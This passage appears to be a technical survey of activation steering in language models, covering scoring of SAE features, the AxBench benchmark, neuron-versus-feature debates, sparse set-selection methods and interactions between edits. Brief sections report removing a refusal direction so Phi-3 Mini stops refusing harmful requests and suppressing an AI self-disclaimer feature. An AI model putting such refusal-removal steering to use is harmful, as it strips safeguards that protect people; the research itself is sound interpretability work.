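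Gradients work equally well on neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by its gradient. The author found that this method chooses candidates well but overestimates the effect of larger edits, and attributes the error to normalisation and downstream layers. In a reply to a reader, the author adds that around five late-layer neurons are sometimes enough to flip the model's decision. Many of the chosen neurons had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic tokens, so a search for neurons with a clear subject, such as Seattle, would have missed them.

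### Features that detect a property and features that produce it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make the model write something. Its scores for the two roles both start with the logit lens, which normalises a feature's direction and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, skipping any later layers. The 20 tokens with the highest results form the feature's list Lᵢ.

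For the input score, Arad and colleagues collect between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and take the most activating token from each. If Tᵢ is the set of these tokens, then

inputᵢ = (number of tokens in Tᵢ that are also in Lᵢ) / (number of tokens in Tᵢ)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature by ten times the largest feature value found there. They then look up the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

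P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

outputᵢ = P with the edit − P without it

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is 0.9996 even for a token at rank 100. In practice, the score is close to the increase in probability of the listed token that the model favours most. On a neutral prompt the second term is close to zero, so one forward pass per feature is enough.

Two of their features show the difference between a high input score and a high output score. One, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate amplification did not bring the concept into the text, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, it made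 the model continue a sentence about a woman by mentioning a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores but output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored high on both. Those that did tended to produce associated words when amplified. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

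The researchers then steered with each feature and counted how many of its listed tokens appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 without selection and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Selecting only features from late layers gave an average of about 0.8, so depth explains some of the gain but not all of it. Some of the gain is also circular, because the output score and the test both use tokens from the same list.

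Using the output score as the only filter could also discard useful features. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they play intermediate roles. A feature that affects refusal or tone through later layers, for example, may not promote any particular word after "In my experience,".

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, another 2025 paper, drops the list of expected tokens. Its score, Delta Token Confidence, is the change in the model's confidence when the experimenter amplifies a feature. Token confidence is usually defined as the average negative log-probability of the k most likely next tokens:

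C = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ

C is high when one token dominates, because the runners-up have tiny probabilities. With k = 2, a 50–50 split gives 0.69 and a 90–10 split gives 1.20. In the paper's tests on three models, selecting features by C improved steering by about 53% over selecting them by the output score. But C doesn't depend on which tokens gain probability. An edit that swapped the probabilities of "Seattle" and "Rome" would leave it unchanged. An edit that made the model repeat one word forever could score very well. The experimenter can use C to find features with a strong effect on the output, but still has to check what that effect is.

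The same split between detecting and producing appears when researchers build a direction from scratch. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, take a sentence x with its actual next word y, such as "she", and an alternative y′, such as "he". They average one of two differences over many sentences:

h(x, y) − h(x, y′)

∇ₕL(x, y) − ∇ₕL(x, y′)

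One method compares activations once each word is in the text. Another compares gradients of the loss for predicting each word. Across 15 tasks and ten models, methods based on activation values were best at recognising the concept, and methods based on gradients were best at changing the output. The strongest interventions both used gradients with respect to the weights and edited the weights, but activation gradients achieved most of the gain.

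Timing is a partial explanation. The model's state before the pronoun is the same whichever pronoun follows, so the activation method has to read the state after the pronoun. An edit has to act earlier, when the model is predicting the pronoun, and gradients are available there. When Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE features from the earlier state, detection got worse. Steering improved in most models but remained far less effective than with the gradient methods.

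### Why a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect

Labels have the same weakness as the activity scores, because they also depend on when a feature is active. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated it most strongly. Without edits, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature at a strength of 1000 reduced this to zero, and at 500 the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer.

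These edits are large relative to the stream's average length of about 1577 at that layer, and only a minority of the samples at 500 were fully coherent. The evidence is clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where moving a disclaimer feature by −200 replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we" and the text stayed coherent by every measure used. A label that accurately describes when a feature is active in the unedited model can therefore be wrong about what happens at other strengths.

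It is unclear how common such switches are. One of the two comparison features in Qwen responded steadily as the strength rose, and the other's apparent switch was the text breaking down. A preregistered check of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switch, because the text had already degenerated at the strengths that changed its style. Most features may therefore have no second behaviour beyond their label, but steering at one strength is not enough to rule one out.

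*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* supports this with a broader comparison. It ranked 90 SAEs by how interpretable their features were and by how well they steered. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was about 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time. The association disappeared among features chosen for high Delta Token Confidence. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they do not show how well a single feature's label predicts its effect.

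### AxBench and the reply to it

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, brought these doubts to wide attention. It draws concepts from the labels of SAE features in layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, 500 for each layer, and tests whether a method can bring each concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates every answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept (c), fluency (f) and adherence to the instruction (a). The score is the harmonic mean:

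score = 3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/a)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a method gets no credit for producing nonsense that mentions the concept.

SAE features did badly, as the comparison by Arad and colleagues shows:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit of activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
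| LoRA (a small trained change to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained with weak supervision) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best by a wide margin. The difference of means, which needs no dictionary, also beat the SAE.

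Arad and colleagues reply that AxBench chose the wrong features. Their filter raises SAEs to roughly three times the reported score, ahead of ReFT-r1 in layer 31. They also say SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score in layer 20, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA's 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1's higher score of 0.630, it would be 87%.

Even without any filter, Arad and colleagues' rerun scored 0.387 in layer 31, up from 0.140, which weakens the reply further. They attribute the increase to different sample instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the filter improved the score by 86% in layer 20 but only 21% in layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with a single feature, so the filter drops concepts whose features score poorly rather than finding better features for them. The other methods' averages still include those concepts.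 The results support the view that output scores identify features worth steering with, but they do not show that SAEs can steer towards an arbitrary concept nearly as well as trained methods.

By 2026, whether SAE features steered better than dense directions depended on the task and on the number of features. Liu and colleagues found that sums of many SAE features often beat a dense difference of means. On sentiment in Llama-2-7B, the best SAE method succeeded in 66.9% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the dense vector. On knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, however, the dense vector did slightly better than every SAE method, with 60.3% against 60.1% for the best of them. Drechsel and Herbold, who needed one direction per concept, found that pretrained SAE features performed far worse than gradient-based directions. Neither comparison included prompting, so AxBench's finding that prompting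 outperformed the steering methods it tested still stands. The gradient-based directions are also attractive candidates for a small edit, although each involves many neurons.

### Features or neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which challenges the assumption behind SAEs that neurons are a bad basis for describing what a model computes. It also reports that about a hundred neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement on a standard benchmark. A basis is sparse in this sense if few of its units affect the output, even if many are active. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that neurons in Gemma-2-2B exceed an activity threshold 10–25% of the time. Selecting neurons by activity would therefore leave many candidates, but selecting them by their effect on the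 output might not.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He also reports that almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data.

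He proposes recursive generalisation instead of superposition, with each neuron acquiring related meanings as it develops. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". The newsletter thezvi quotes his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. If these results hold up, an experimenter could build a readable library of neurons without training an SAE.

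The share of neurons counted as having one job depends heavily on the test used. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and that he now says about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The 2023 count used a different and apparently stricter test, which included a neuron only if a short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in its activity. According to an older source, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of MLP neurons in a standard model, and for 60% after a change to the nonlinear function.

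Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the work interesting but says it doesn't significantly change the field's picture. He also doubts that a plausible explanation of a neuron can be guaranteed complete, since the neuron might do something different in combination with others. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the technical companion paper has not yet appeared.

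The dispute matters less for choosing candidates than its intensity suggests. Most of the essay's examples concern what makes a neuron fire, which is also what SAE labels describe. A neuron with one clear meaning may still have little effect on the output, or an unexpected one. Interventions, such as Goodfire's edit of 18 neurons concerning *The Lion King*, are better evidence. A library can also include both neurons and SAE features. The experimenter can add an MLP neuron's output row and an SAE direction from the same layer, run the model with each, and keep whichever moves the readout further for the same off-target change.

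## Selecting a set from first-order effect estimates

Even 200 candidates form too many sets to test in the model. Most methods therefore choose a set from estimated effects and run the edited model only at the end. The estimates are the gradient scores used for ranking candidates, kept separate for each prompt:

g_(i,v) = ∇b(x_i) · u_v(x_i)

Each entry in the effect table G is the predicted change in the readout b on prompt x_i for one unit of strength on candidate v. The table has one column per candidate and one row per prompt. If the readout has several numbers, each prompt takes one row per number, so eight multiple-choice questions with four option logits each take 32 rows.

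If effects are additive, which is only approximately true, an edit with strengths β changes the readouts by Gβ. The aim is to find a β whose entries are nearly all zero and for which Gβ is close to the desired change q. Each candidate has the same strength on every prompt.

Filling the table takes little compute, because one backward pass gives a whole row. For the sentence-completion task that Zhang studied, with 576 candidates and 64 prompts, 64 backward passes give all 36,864 entries. Measuring every entry instead would take 36,864 runs of the edited model.

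A small invented table shows how the selection methods differ. Two prompts each need the margin to rise by 4, and three candidates are available, with directions of length one at separate sites:

| | A | B | C | Wanted change q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |

B is nearly a duplicate of A, and C affects only the second prompt. The relative error left by each candidate, used alone at its best strength, is 0.51 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.71 for C. No single candidate is enough at a tolerance of 0.4, but either A or B is enough at 0.6, so there are then two sets of minimum size.

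### Ranking candidates one at a time

Top-k selection scores each candidate by |g_v · q|, where g_v is the candidate's column, and keeps the k highest. It needs only one pass over the table. In the example, the scores are 20 for A, 18.8 for B and 12 for C, so top-2 keeps A and B.

A and B make a poor pair because B adds almost nothing to what A can do. They can still fit q exactly, but only at strengths of 58 and −60, where their effects nearly cancel. On the first prompt, 4 × 58 − 3.8 × 60 = 232 − 228 = 4. The energy is 58² + 60² = 6,964, and no real model would respond linearly to an edit of that size.

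A penalty on the squared strengths, called ridge, prevents such extremes. With a penalty weight of 1, A and B get strengths of 0.67 and 0.49, and their relative error is 0.52, no better than A alone. Under the same penalty, A and C have a relative error of 0.06.

### Matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) avoids the duplicate by scoring candidates against what is still missing, which is called the residual r. At the start r equals q. Each round gives every unused candidate the score

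(g_v · r)² / ‖g_v‖²

This is how much the squared error would fall if v were fitted to the residual on its own. OMP adds the candidate with the highest score, refits the strengths of all chosen candidates together by least squares, and computes the new residual r = q − Gβ. It stops when the residual is small enough, progress stalls, or the budget runs out.

In the first round, A scores 23.5, B 23.2 and C 16. OMP picks A at strength 1.18, which leaves r = (−0.71, 2.82). The edit slightly overshoots the target on the first prompt and falls far short on the second. B's score falls to 0.001, while C scores 7.97. OMP then adds C, and the joint refit gives A and C a strength of 1 each, which fits q exactly with an energy of 2. With a tolerance of 0.6, OMP would have stopped after A.

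The joint refit makes the residual perpendicular to every chosen column, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) traces OMP's name to this property. Plain matching pursuit leaves earlier strengths unchanged, so its residual is only guaranteed to be perpendicular to the latest pick, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes. In the example, it would keep A at 1.18 and end with an error of 0.12. If all the columns were perpendicular and of equal length, refitting would not change the earlier strengths, and OMP would pick the same candidates as top-k.

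Zhang's version, Driver-OMP, can also account for side effects by adding rows for the preservation prompts, where the wanted change is zero. Suppose that A shifts the readout on one such prompt by 2 per unit of strength and that B and C do not shift it. The columns are then A = (4, 1, 2), B = (3.8, 0.9, 0) and C = (0, 3, 0). In the first round A's score falls to 19.0, so OMP picks B, which has nearly the same effect on the target but no side effect on this prompt. It then adds C and fits all three rows exactly with an energy of 2.1.

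OMP keeps every early pick, so it can miss a smaller set. Theorems guarantee that it finds the right set, but only when the columns are not strongly correlated. Zhang points out that effect tables from transformers are typically redundant and highly correlated, and so treats the selected set as a proposal that still has to pass a test in the model.

If each candidate were scored by the error that would remain after the joint refit, B would tie with C in the second round of the example, even though B would need a strength of −60. Each fits q exactly alongside A.

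*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses this kind of score and runs into the same problem. Its method aims instead to make SAE features active about as often as they are in example texts. It approximates the mismatch by a quadratic function of the feature strengths, adds one feature at a time, and calculates how far the function would fall if all the strengths were readjusted. When a new feature adds almost no curvature, the formula gives it an enormous strength. Morise therefore sets a limit on how far the feature statistics may drift from those of reference texts, and excludes features that would exceed that limit.

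Morise tested the method by steering Llama-3.1-8B to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as a question about causes or about alternatives. Another language model judged how well the questions matched the intended kind, and four of the seven kinds scored above 0.9 at the best strength. The selection uses only the SAE and recorded feature frequencies, so it doesn't estimate how the edit affects later layers. It also isn't aimed at very small sets, and Morise fixed the number of features at 100 in the tests on Gemma-2-9B.

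### Coverage

Matching pursuit tries to hit each target exactly. Zhang's other method, Coverage-Driver, looks for a set in which every prompt gets enough of a push in the right direction. For row j and candidate v it computes the share of the wanted change that one unit of strength would supply:

a_(j,v) = g_(j,v) / q_j, limited to between 0 and 1

The coverage of a set S is then

C(S) = Σ_j w_j min(1, Σ_(v in S) a_(j,v))

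where w_j is the weight of row j. The cap at 1 means that a row earns no further credit once it is covered. A push in the wrong direction counts as zero, so Zhang's full formulation enters each direction twice, once with its sign reversed.

With all weights set to 1, A covers (1, 0.25), B covers (0.95, 0.225) and C covers (0, 0.75). Coverage-Driver picks A first because it has the largest total, 1.25. B would now add only 0.225, because the first row is already full, while C would add 0.75. Coverage-Driver therefore picks C, which fills the second row, and a joint refit sets both strengths to 1. Coverage-Driver refits only once, at the end, whereas Driver-OMP refits after each pick.

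Coverage depends on what counts as one unit of strength. Halving the length of A's direction would reduce A's coverage to (0.5, 0.125), and B would be selected first. The OMP score would not change, because it divides by the column's squared length. Pair-specific directions have a natural unit, since a strength of 1 replaces the activation with its value on the partner prompt, but a fixed direction scaled to length one has no such unit.

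The advantage of coverage is that it is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a candidate never increases as the set grows. Adding B increases coverage by 1.175 when the set is empty, by 0.225 when it contains A, and by nothing when it contains A and C. This holds in general because every contribution is non-negative and each row's total is capped, so the more a row already has, the less the next contribution can add.

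Submodularity guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Suppose the best set of k candidates has coverage C\*, and the greedy set has reached C so far. Adding all k members of the best set would bring coverage to at least C\*. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must sum to at least C\* − C, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. For sets of eight, the bound is 66%.

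This guarantee applies only to C(S) under a limit on the number of candidates. Zhang notes that it does not automatically hold with unequal costs, early stopping or extra rules about which candidates may be combined. More importantly, a set can have high coverage and still fit the effect table poorly. For example, a candidate D = (40, 4) would cover both rows completely, because the cap discards the tenfold overshoot on the first. Yet even at its best strength, D leaves a relative error of 0.63, which is worse than A alone. Theorems about coverage also cannot establish how the real model will respond to the edit.

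### Sparse regression

The methods so far add one candidate at a time. Sparse regression fits all the strengths at once, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. The elastic net minimises

½‖q − Gβ‖² + λ₁ Σ|β_v| + ½λ₂ Σβ_v²

The first penalty sets some strengths to exactly zero. When λ₂ = 0, the method is called the lasso. As λ₁ is lowered from a high value, A enters the set below λ₁ = 20 and C below about 10.3, while B never enters. The lasso selects the same set as OMP, but it also shrinks the strengths, to 0.92 for A and 0.81 for C at λ₁ = 2. An experimenter would therefore normally refit the strengths without the penalty after choosing the set.

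The squared penalty favours larger sets. Of all the exact fits in the example, the one with the lowest energy uses all three candidates, at strengths of 0.53, 0.49 and 1.01. It splits strength between A and B and has an energy of 1.54, compared with 2 for the fit using only A and C. In the elastic net with λ₁ = 2, B enters the set once λ₂ exceeds about 0.16. Including both A and B can still be useful when near-duplicates are unreliable individually.

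The elastic net is a convex problem, so solvers can find its optimum without trying sets one by one. However, they need many passes over the table for each combination of penalties, and the experimenter cannot directly set the number of candidates to, say, eight. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, instead penalises the expected number of nonzero strengths, using gradient descent to train a soft on–off gate for every SAE direction. This penalty is closer to the real aim of finding a small set, but it makes the problem non-convex, so the result can depend on the starting point.

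### Rebuilding a steering vector from a few features

*Line of Sight* uses its gates to approximate an existing concept vector, and several researchers have done the same with steering vectors. The columns of the table are then SAE directions, and the target is a dense vector v in activation space instead of a change in readouts. This requires no gradients of the behaviour, but a close match to v does not guarantee the same effect, since a small missing part of v may be what produces it.

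Running a steering vector v through the SAE's encoder fails to identify the features that make it up. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) tested this on a vector for corrigibility (willingness to be corrected) in Gemma-2-2B. The strongest feature had a value of 95.0. Encoding a vector of zeros gave the same feature a value of 89.1, and three more of the top five features stayed the same. Steering vectors are much shorter than normal activations, so the encoder's output came mostly from its own bias term. Lengthening the vector did not help, because subtracting one group of prompts' activations from another's removes components present in every normal activation.

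The encoder also cannot return negative values. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on either group of prompts were more active on the negative group, so a faithful description of the vector needs negative strengths. One such feature had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on any of the prompts. The encoder gave the first a value of zero and the second a positive value, although the vector actually represented a reduction in the first. As with A and B, allowing negative strengths does not fully settle which of the two belongs in the set, because subtracting one is much like adding the other.

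Gradient pursuit picks SAE directions without using the encoder, much as matching pursuit does, but updates the strengths with a gradient step where OMP would solve the full least-squares problem. A forum post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, applied it to a direction in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Removing this direction from the residual stream at all layers makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. A reconstruction from two SAE features worked better than the original direction and did not reduce accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Judging by the texts that activate them most, both features appear to be related to refusal, and one seems to respond more to apologies. Sparse regression and a comparison of average feature values on harmful and harmless prompts each chose the same two features.

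This is an encouraging result for small sets, although the paper reports doubts about its robustness. It rests on 100 samples and a single safety classifier, and performance got worse with more or fewer features. The original direction came from an indirect calculation on the weights of a modified model, so it may have been a weak baseline. The same method did less well on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In Phi-3 Mini, a three-feature reconstruction steered less effectively than the original vector, and in two Gemma models the search found no sparse combination that reproduced the vector's effect.

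### How far the linear estimate can be trusted

A set that fits the effect table can still fail in the model. Zhang uses Taylor's theorem to bound the difference between the actual change F(β) and the predicted one:

‖F(β) − Gβ‖ ≤ (L_S / 2) × E(β)

Here E(β) is the energy of the edit, and L_S is the largest curvature of the model's response to edits on the set S within the allowed energy. Doubling all the strengths quadruples the energy and therefore the bound. Dividing by ‖q‖ shows that the real relative error is at most the predicted relative error plus L_S E(β) / (2‖q‖).

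Suppose L_S = 1 in the example, where ‖q‖ = 5.66. For A and C the bound is 1, which adds at most 0.18 to a predicted error of zero, so the pair is certain to pass at 0.4. For A and B the predicted error is also zero, but the bound is 3,482, so the prediction is useless.

L_S is hard to obtain for a real model because it requires the worst curvature over every permitted combination of strengths. The bound is more useful as an argument for keeping energy low than as a way to certify a particular edit, so finding out whether a set works requires running the model.

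### Greedy search on the real model

Nonlinear greedy search runs the edited model during selection. In Zhang's version, each round uses the residual from the effect table to shortlist up to 32 unused candidates. It adds each one to the current set in turn, refits the strengths by ridge regression and runs the edited model. It then keeps the candidate that gives the lowest measured error. The strengths still come from the linear table, so the model runs affect only which candidate is chosen.

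Eight rounds of 32 trials make up to 256 trial edits, each of which has to run on every prompt. The costs for Zhang's task with 576 candidates and 64 prompts compare as follows, once the effect table exists:

| Method | Work on the effect table, for eight candidates | Runs of the edited model during selection |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | One pass, one refit | None |
| Matching pursuit | Up to eight passes, a refit after each | None |
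| Coverage | Up to eight passes, one refit | None |
| Elastic net | Many passes for each pair of penalties | None |
| Nonlinear greedy | Up to eight passes, 256 refits | Up to 16,384 |

Without the shortlist, the last figure would be about 293,000.

### Zhang's comparison

Zhang compared all of these except the elastic net, with randomly chosen sets as a baseline. The first task is indirect object identification (IOI). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, gets about 80% of such prompts right. IOI is a standard test case in interpretability research because, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out much of how the model does it. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in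 seven classes, including heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence and heads that suppress the wrong one.

Zhang used 64 pairs of IOI prompts in each of ten runs with different random seeds. In each pair, the edit acts on the source prompt, and the partner prompt supplies the target. The readout is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, with both names taken from the partner prompt. The 576 candidates are the model's 144 attention heads, each taken at four token positions: the end of the prompt, the two mentions of the subject and the mention of the indirect object.

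The second task uses MMLU questions from the humanities and from science and technology (STEM), with Qwen3-4B as the model. The readout is the logits of the four answer options. The 108 candidates are the attention output, the MLP output and the whole residual stream at each of 36 layers. Each category had three runs of eight questions, and each question was paired with a version in which the correct option was swapped with a wrong one.

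Every method could choose at most eight candidates, with pair-specific directions. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the relative error over runs, with the number of runs whose error was at or below 0.4 in brackets. An edit that did nothing would have a relative error of 1.

| Method | IOI | Humanities | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.201 ± 0.058 (10 of 10) | 0.279 ± 0.032 (3 of 3) | 0.175 ± 0.035 (3 of 3) |
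| Coverage-Driver | 0.294 ± 0.029 (10 of 10) | 0.152 ± 0.154 (3 of 3) | 0.061 ± 0.033 (3 of 3) |
| Top-k | 0.240 ± 0.035 (10 of 10) | 0.333 ± 0.117 (2 of 3) | 0.221 ± 0.046 (3 of 3) |
| Random | 0.747 ± 0.240 (1 of 10) | 1.209 ± 0.949 (0 of 3) | 1.167 ± 1.141 (0 of 3) |
| Nonlinear greedy | 0.151 ± 0.037 (10 of 10) | 0.073 ± 0.093 (3 of 3) | 0.020 ± 0.012 (3 of 3) |

The effect table clearly contains useful information, since random sets did far worse than any of the others and, on the multiple-choice questions, worse on average than no edit. How the selector uses the table matters less. On IOI, top-k came close to Driver-OMP and beat Coverage-Driver, although it doesn't account for duplicates. Wasted picks do less harm in a set of eight with a ridge penalty than in a set of two. Top-k would probably do worse with only two or three picks, which is the size of set that a search for a minimal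 set is meant to find.

Zhang recommends residual fitting for tasks like these, in which every prompt has its own target, but Coverage-Driver had lower average errors than Driver-OMP in both multiple-choice categories. This is weak evidence for preferring coverage, because there were three runs of eight questions and the standard deviation in the humanities was as large as the mean.

Nonlinear greedy had the lowest average error on all three tasks. Compared with the best method that used linear estimates, it cut the error by a quarter on IOI, by half in the humanities and by two thirds in STEM. This suggests that much of the remaining error of the linear methods comes from the estimate rather than from the available candidates. The extra model runs are practical for a small library. Another option is to use OMP or coverage to propose several sets, then run the real model on each to choose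 between them.

These errors come from the prompts each method used to choose and fit its set, so they do not measure performance on new prompts. They also exclude side effects, which Zhang measured separately and found to be well above the limit on the multiple-choice panels.

The multiple-choice results are weak evidence about minimality in any case, because the 108 candidates probably included one that gives zero error on its own. This candidate is the residual stream after the last layer. If the edit acts at the final token, as it does in Zhang's experiments with attention heads, then editing this candidate at strength 1 replaces the source activation with the partner's. The model then computes exactly the partner's logits, so the error is zero. The selectors could pick up to eight candidates, yet they ended with average errors between 0.02 and 0.33.

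## Whether the effects of several edits add up

Every method that selects a set from a linear effect table assumes that the members' effects add up. Write Δ(S) for the measured change in the readout when an experimenter applies all the edits in S together. The edits are additive if Δ(S) equals the sum of the single effects for every S. For two edits, the pairwise interaction measures the departure from this:

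I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

Suppose the Colosseum prompt needs its margin to rise by 8. Four invented pairs of edits show what can happen:

| Pair | Δ({1}) | Δ({2}) | Δ({1,2}) | I(1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Redundant: either edit is enough | 8 | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| Synergistic: the edits work only together | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Interfering: each edit weakens the other | 5 | 3 | 1 | −7 |

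A minimal set needs only one member of the redundant pair but both members of the synergistic pair, even though any ranking by single effects would put those two last. Redundancy and interference have the same sign of I, so telling them apart requires checking whether the joint effect falls below the larger single effect.

Measuring edits in pairs can also miss an interaction. If three edits work only when all three are present, each edit's individual effect and every pairwise interaction are zero. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove a similar point in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, using an output that is the XOR of three inputs, where some standard interaction scores are zero for every pair. An exact account of Δ(S) therefore also needs a term for each triple and each larger group, up to the whole set.

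### Where interactions arise in a transformer

An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and separate edits can change each of them. Suppose a head gives "Needle" a weight of 0.2, and the value stored there would raise the margin by 5 at full weight. The head then contributes 1 to the margin. Raising the weight to 0.6 adds 2, and doubling the value adds 1, but doing both adds 5. The extra 2 is the interaction between the edits. As Ernst and colleagues point out, first-order estimates made in the unedited model omit such interactions, but re-estimating after the first edit recovers them. Once the value has doubled, the estimated effect of raising the weight goes from 2 to 4.

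Activation functions with thresholds can make edits interact. If a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and its input is −3, one earlier edit that adds 2 doesn't change its output, but two such edits raise the input to 1 and switch the neuron on.

Normalisation tends to make large edits weaken each other. If the stream has length 10 and an edit of length 10 is added at right angles to it, the edit's component is 0.71 after division by the new length. Adding a second edit of the same length, perpendicular to both, reduces the first edit's component to 0.58.

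For small edits, one formula covers all three cases. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, then

I(1,2) ≈ δ₁ᵀ H δ₂

Halving the strength of both edits halves their individual effects but quarters their interaction. If the response curves equally in all directions, the interaction is proportional to δ₁ · δ₂, so similar edits interact unless they are perpendicular. If the response is linear, the effects add up even when the edits have identical directions, although selecting near-duplicate features together is still wasteful.

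In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove an equation of the same form for a patched component and everything that bypasses it. The effect of even a single patch therefore depends on what the rest of the model is processing. Copying a head's activation from prompt A into a run on prompt B can have a different effect from copying it from B into A. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the two directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On IOI with less similar prompts, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. For steering, the relevant effects are those measured on the prompt that the edit will change.

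### Later layers that compensate for an ablation

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described a more organised interaction, in which a later layer appeared to take over the function of an ablated layer of attention heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that this self-repair also occurs after ablating single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

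Part of it comes from normalisation alone. Let S and S′ be the factors by which the final normalisation divides the stream before and after the ablation, and let ΔDE be the change in what the head adds directly to the answer's logit. Without any response from later heads or MLPs,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the logit is 14, the head's direct contribution of 0.5 disappears, and the stream shrinks by about 2%, then Δlogit = 0.28 − 0.51 = −0.23. The change of scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They also found neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier head's output. Removing the head leaves these neurons less to cancel, so the logit falls by less than the head's contribution.

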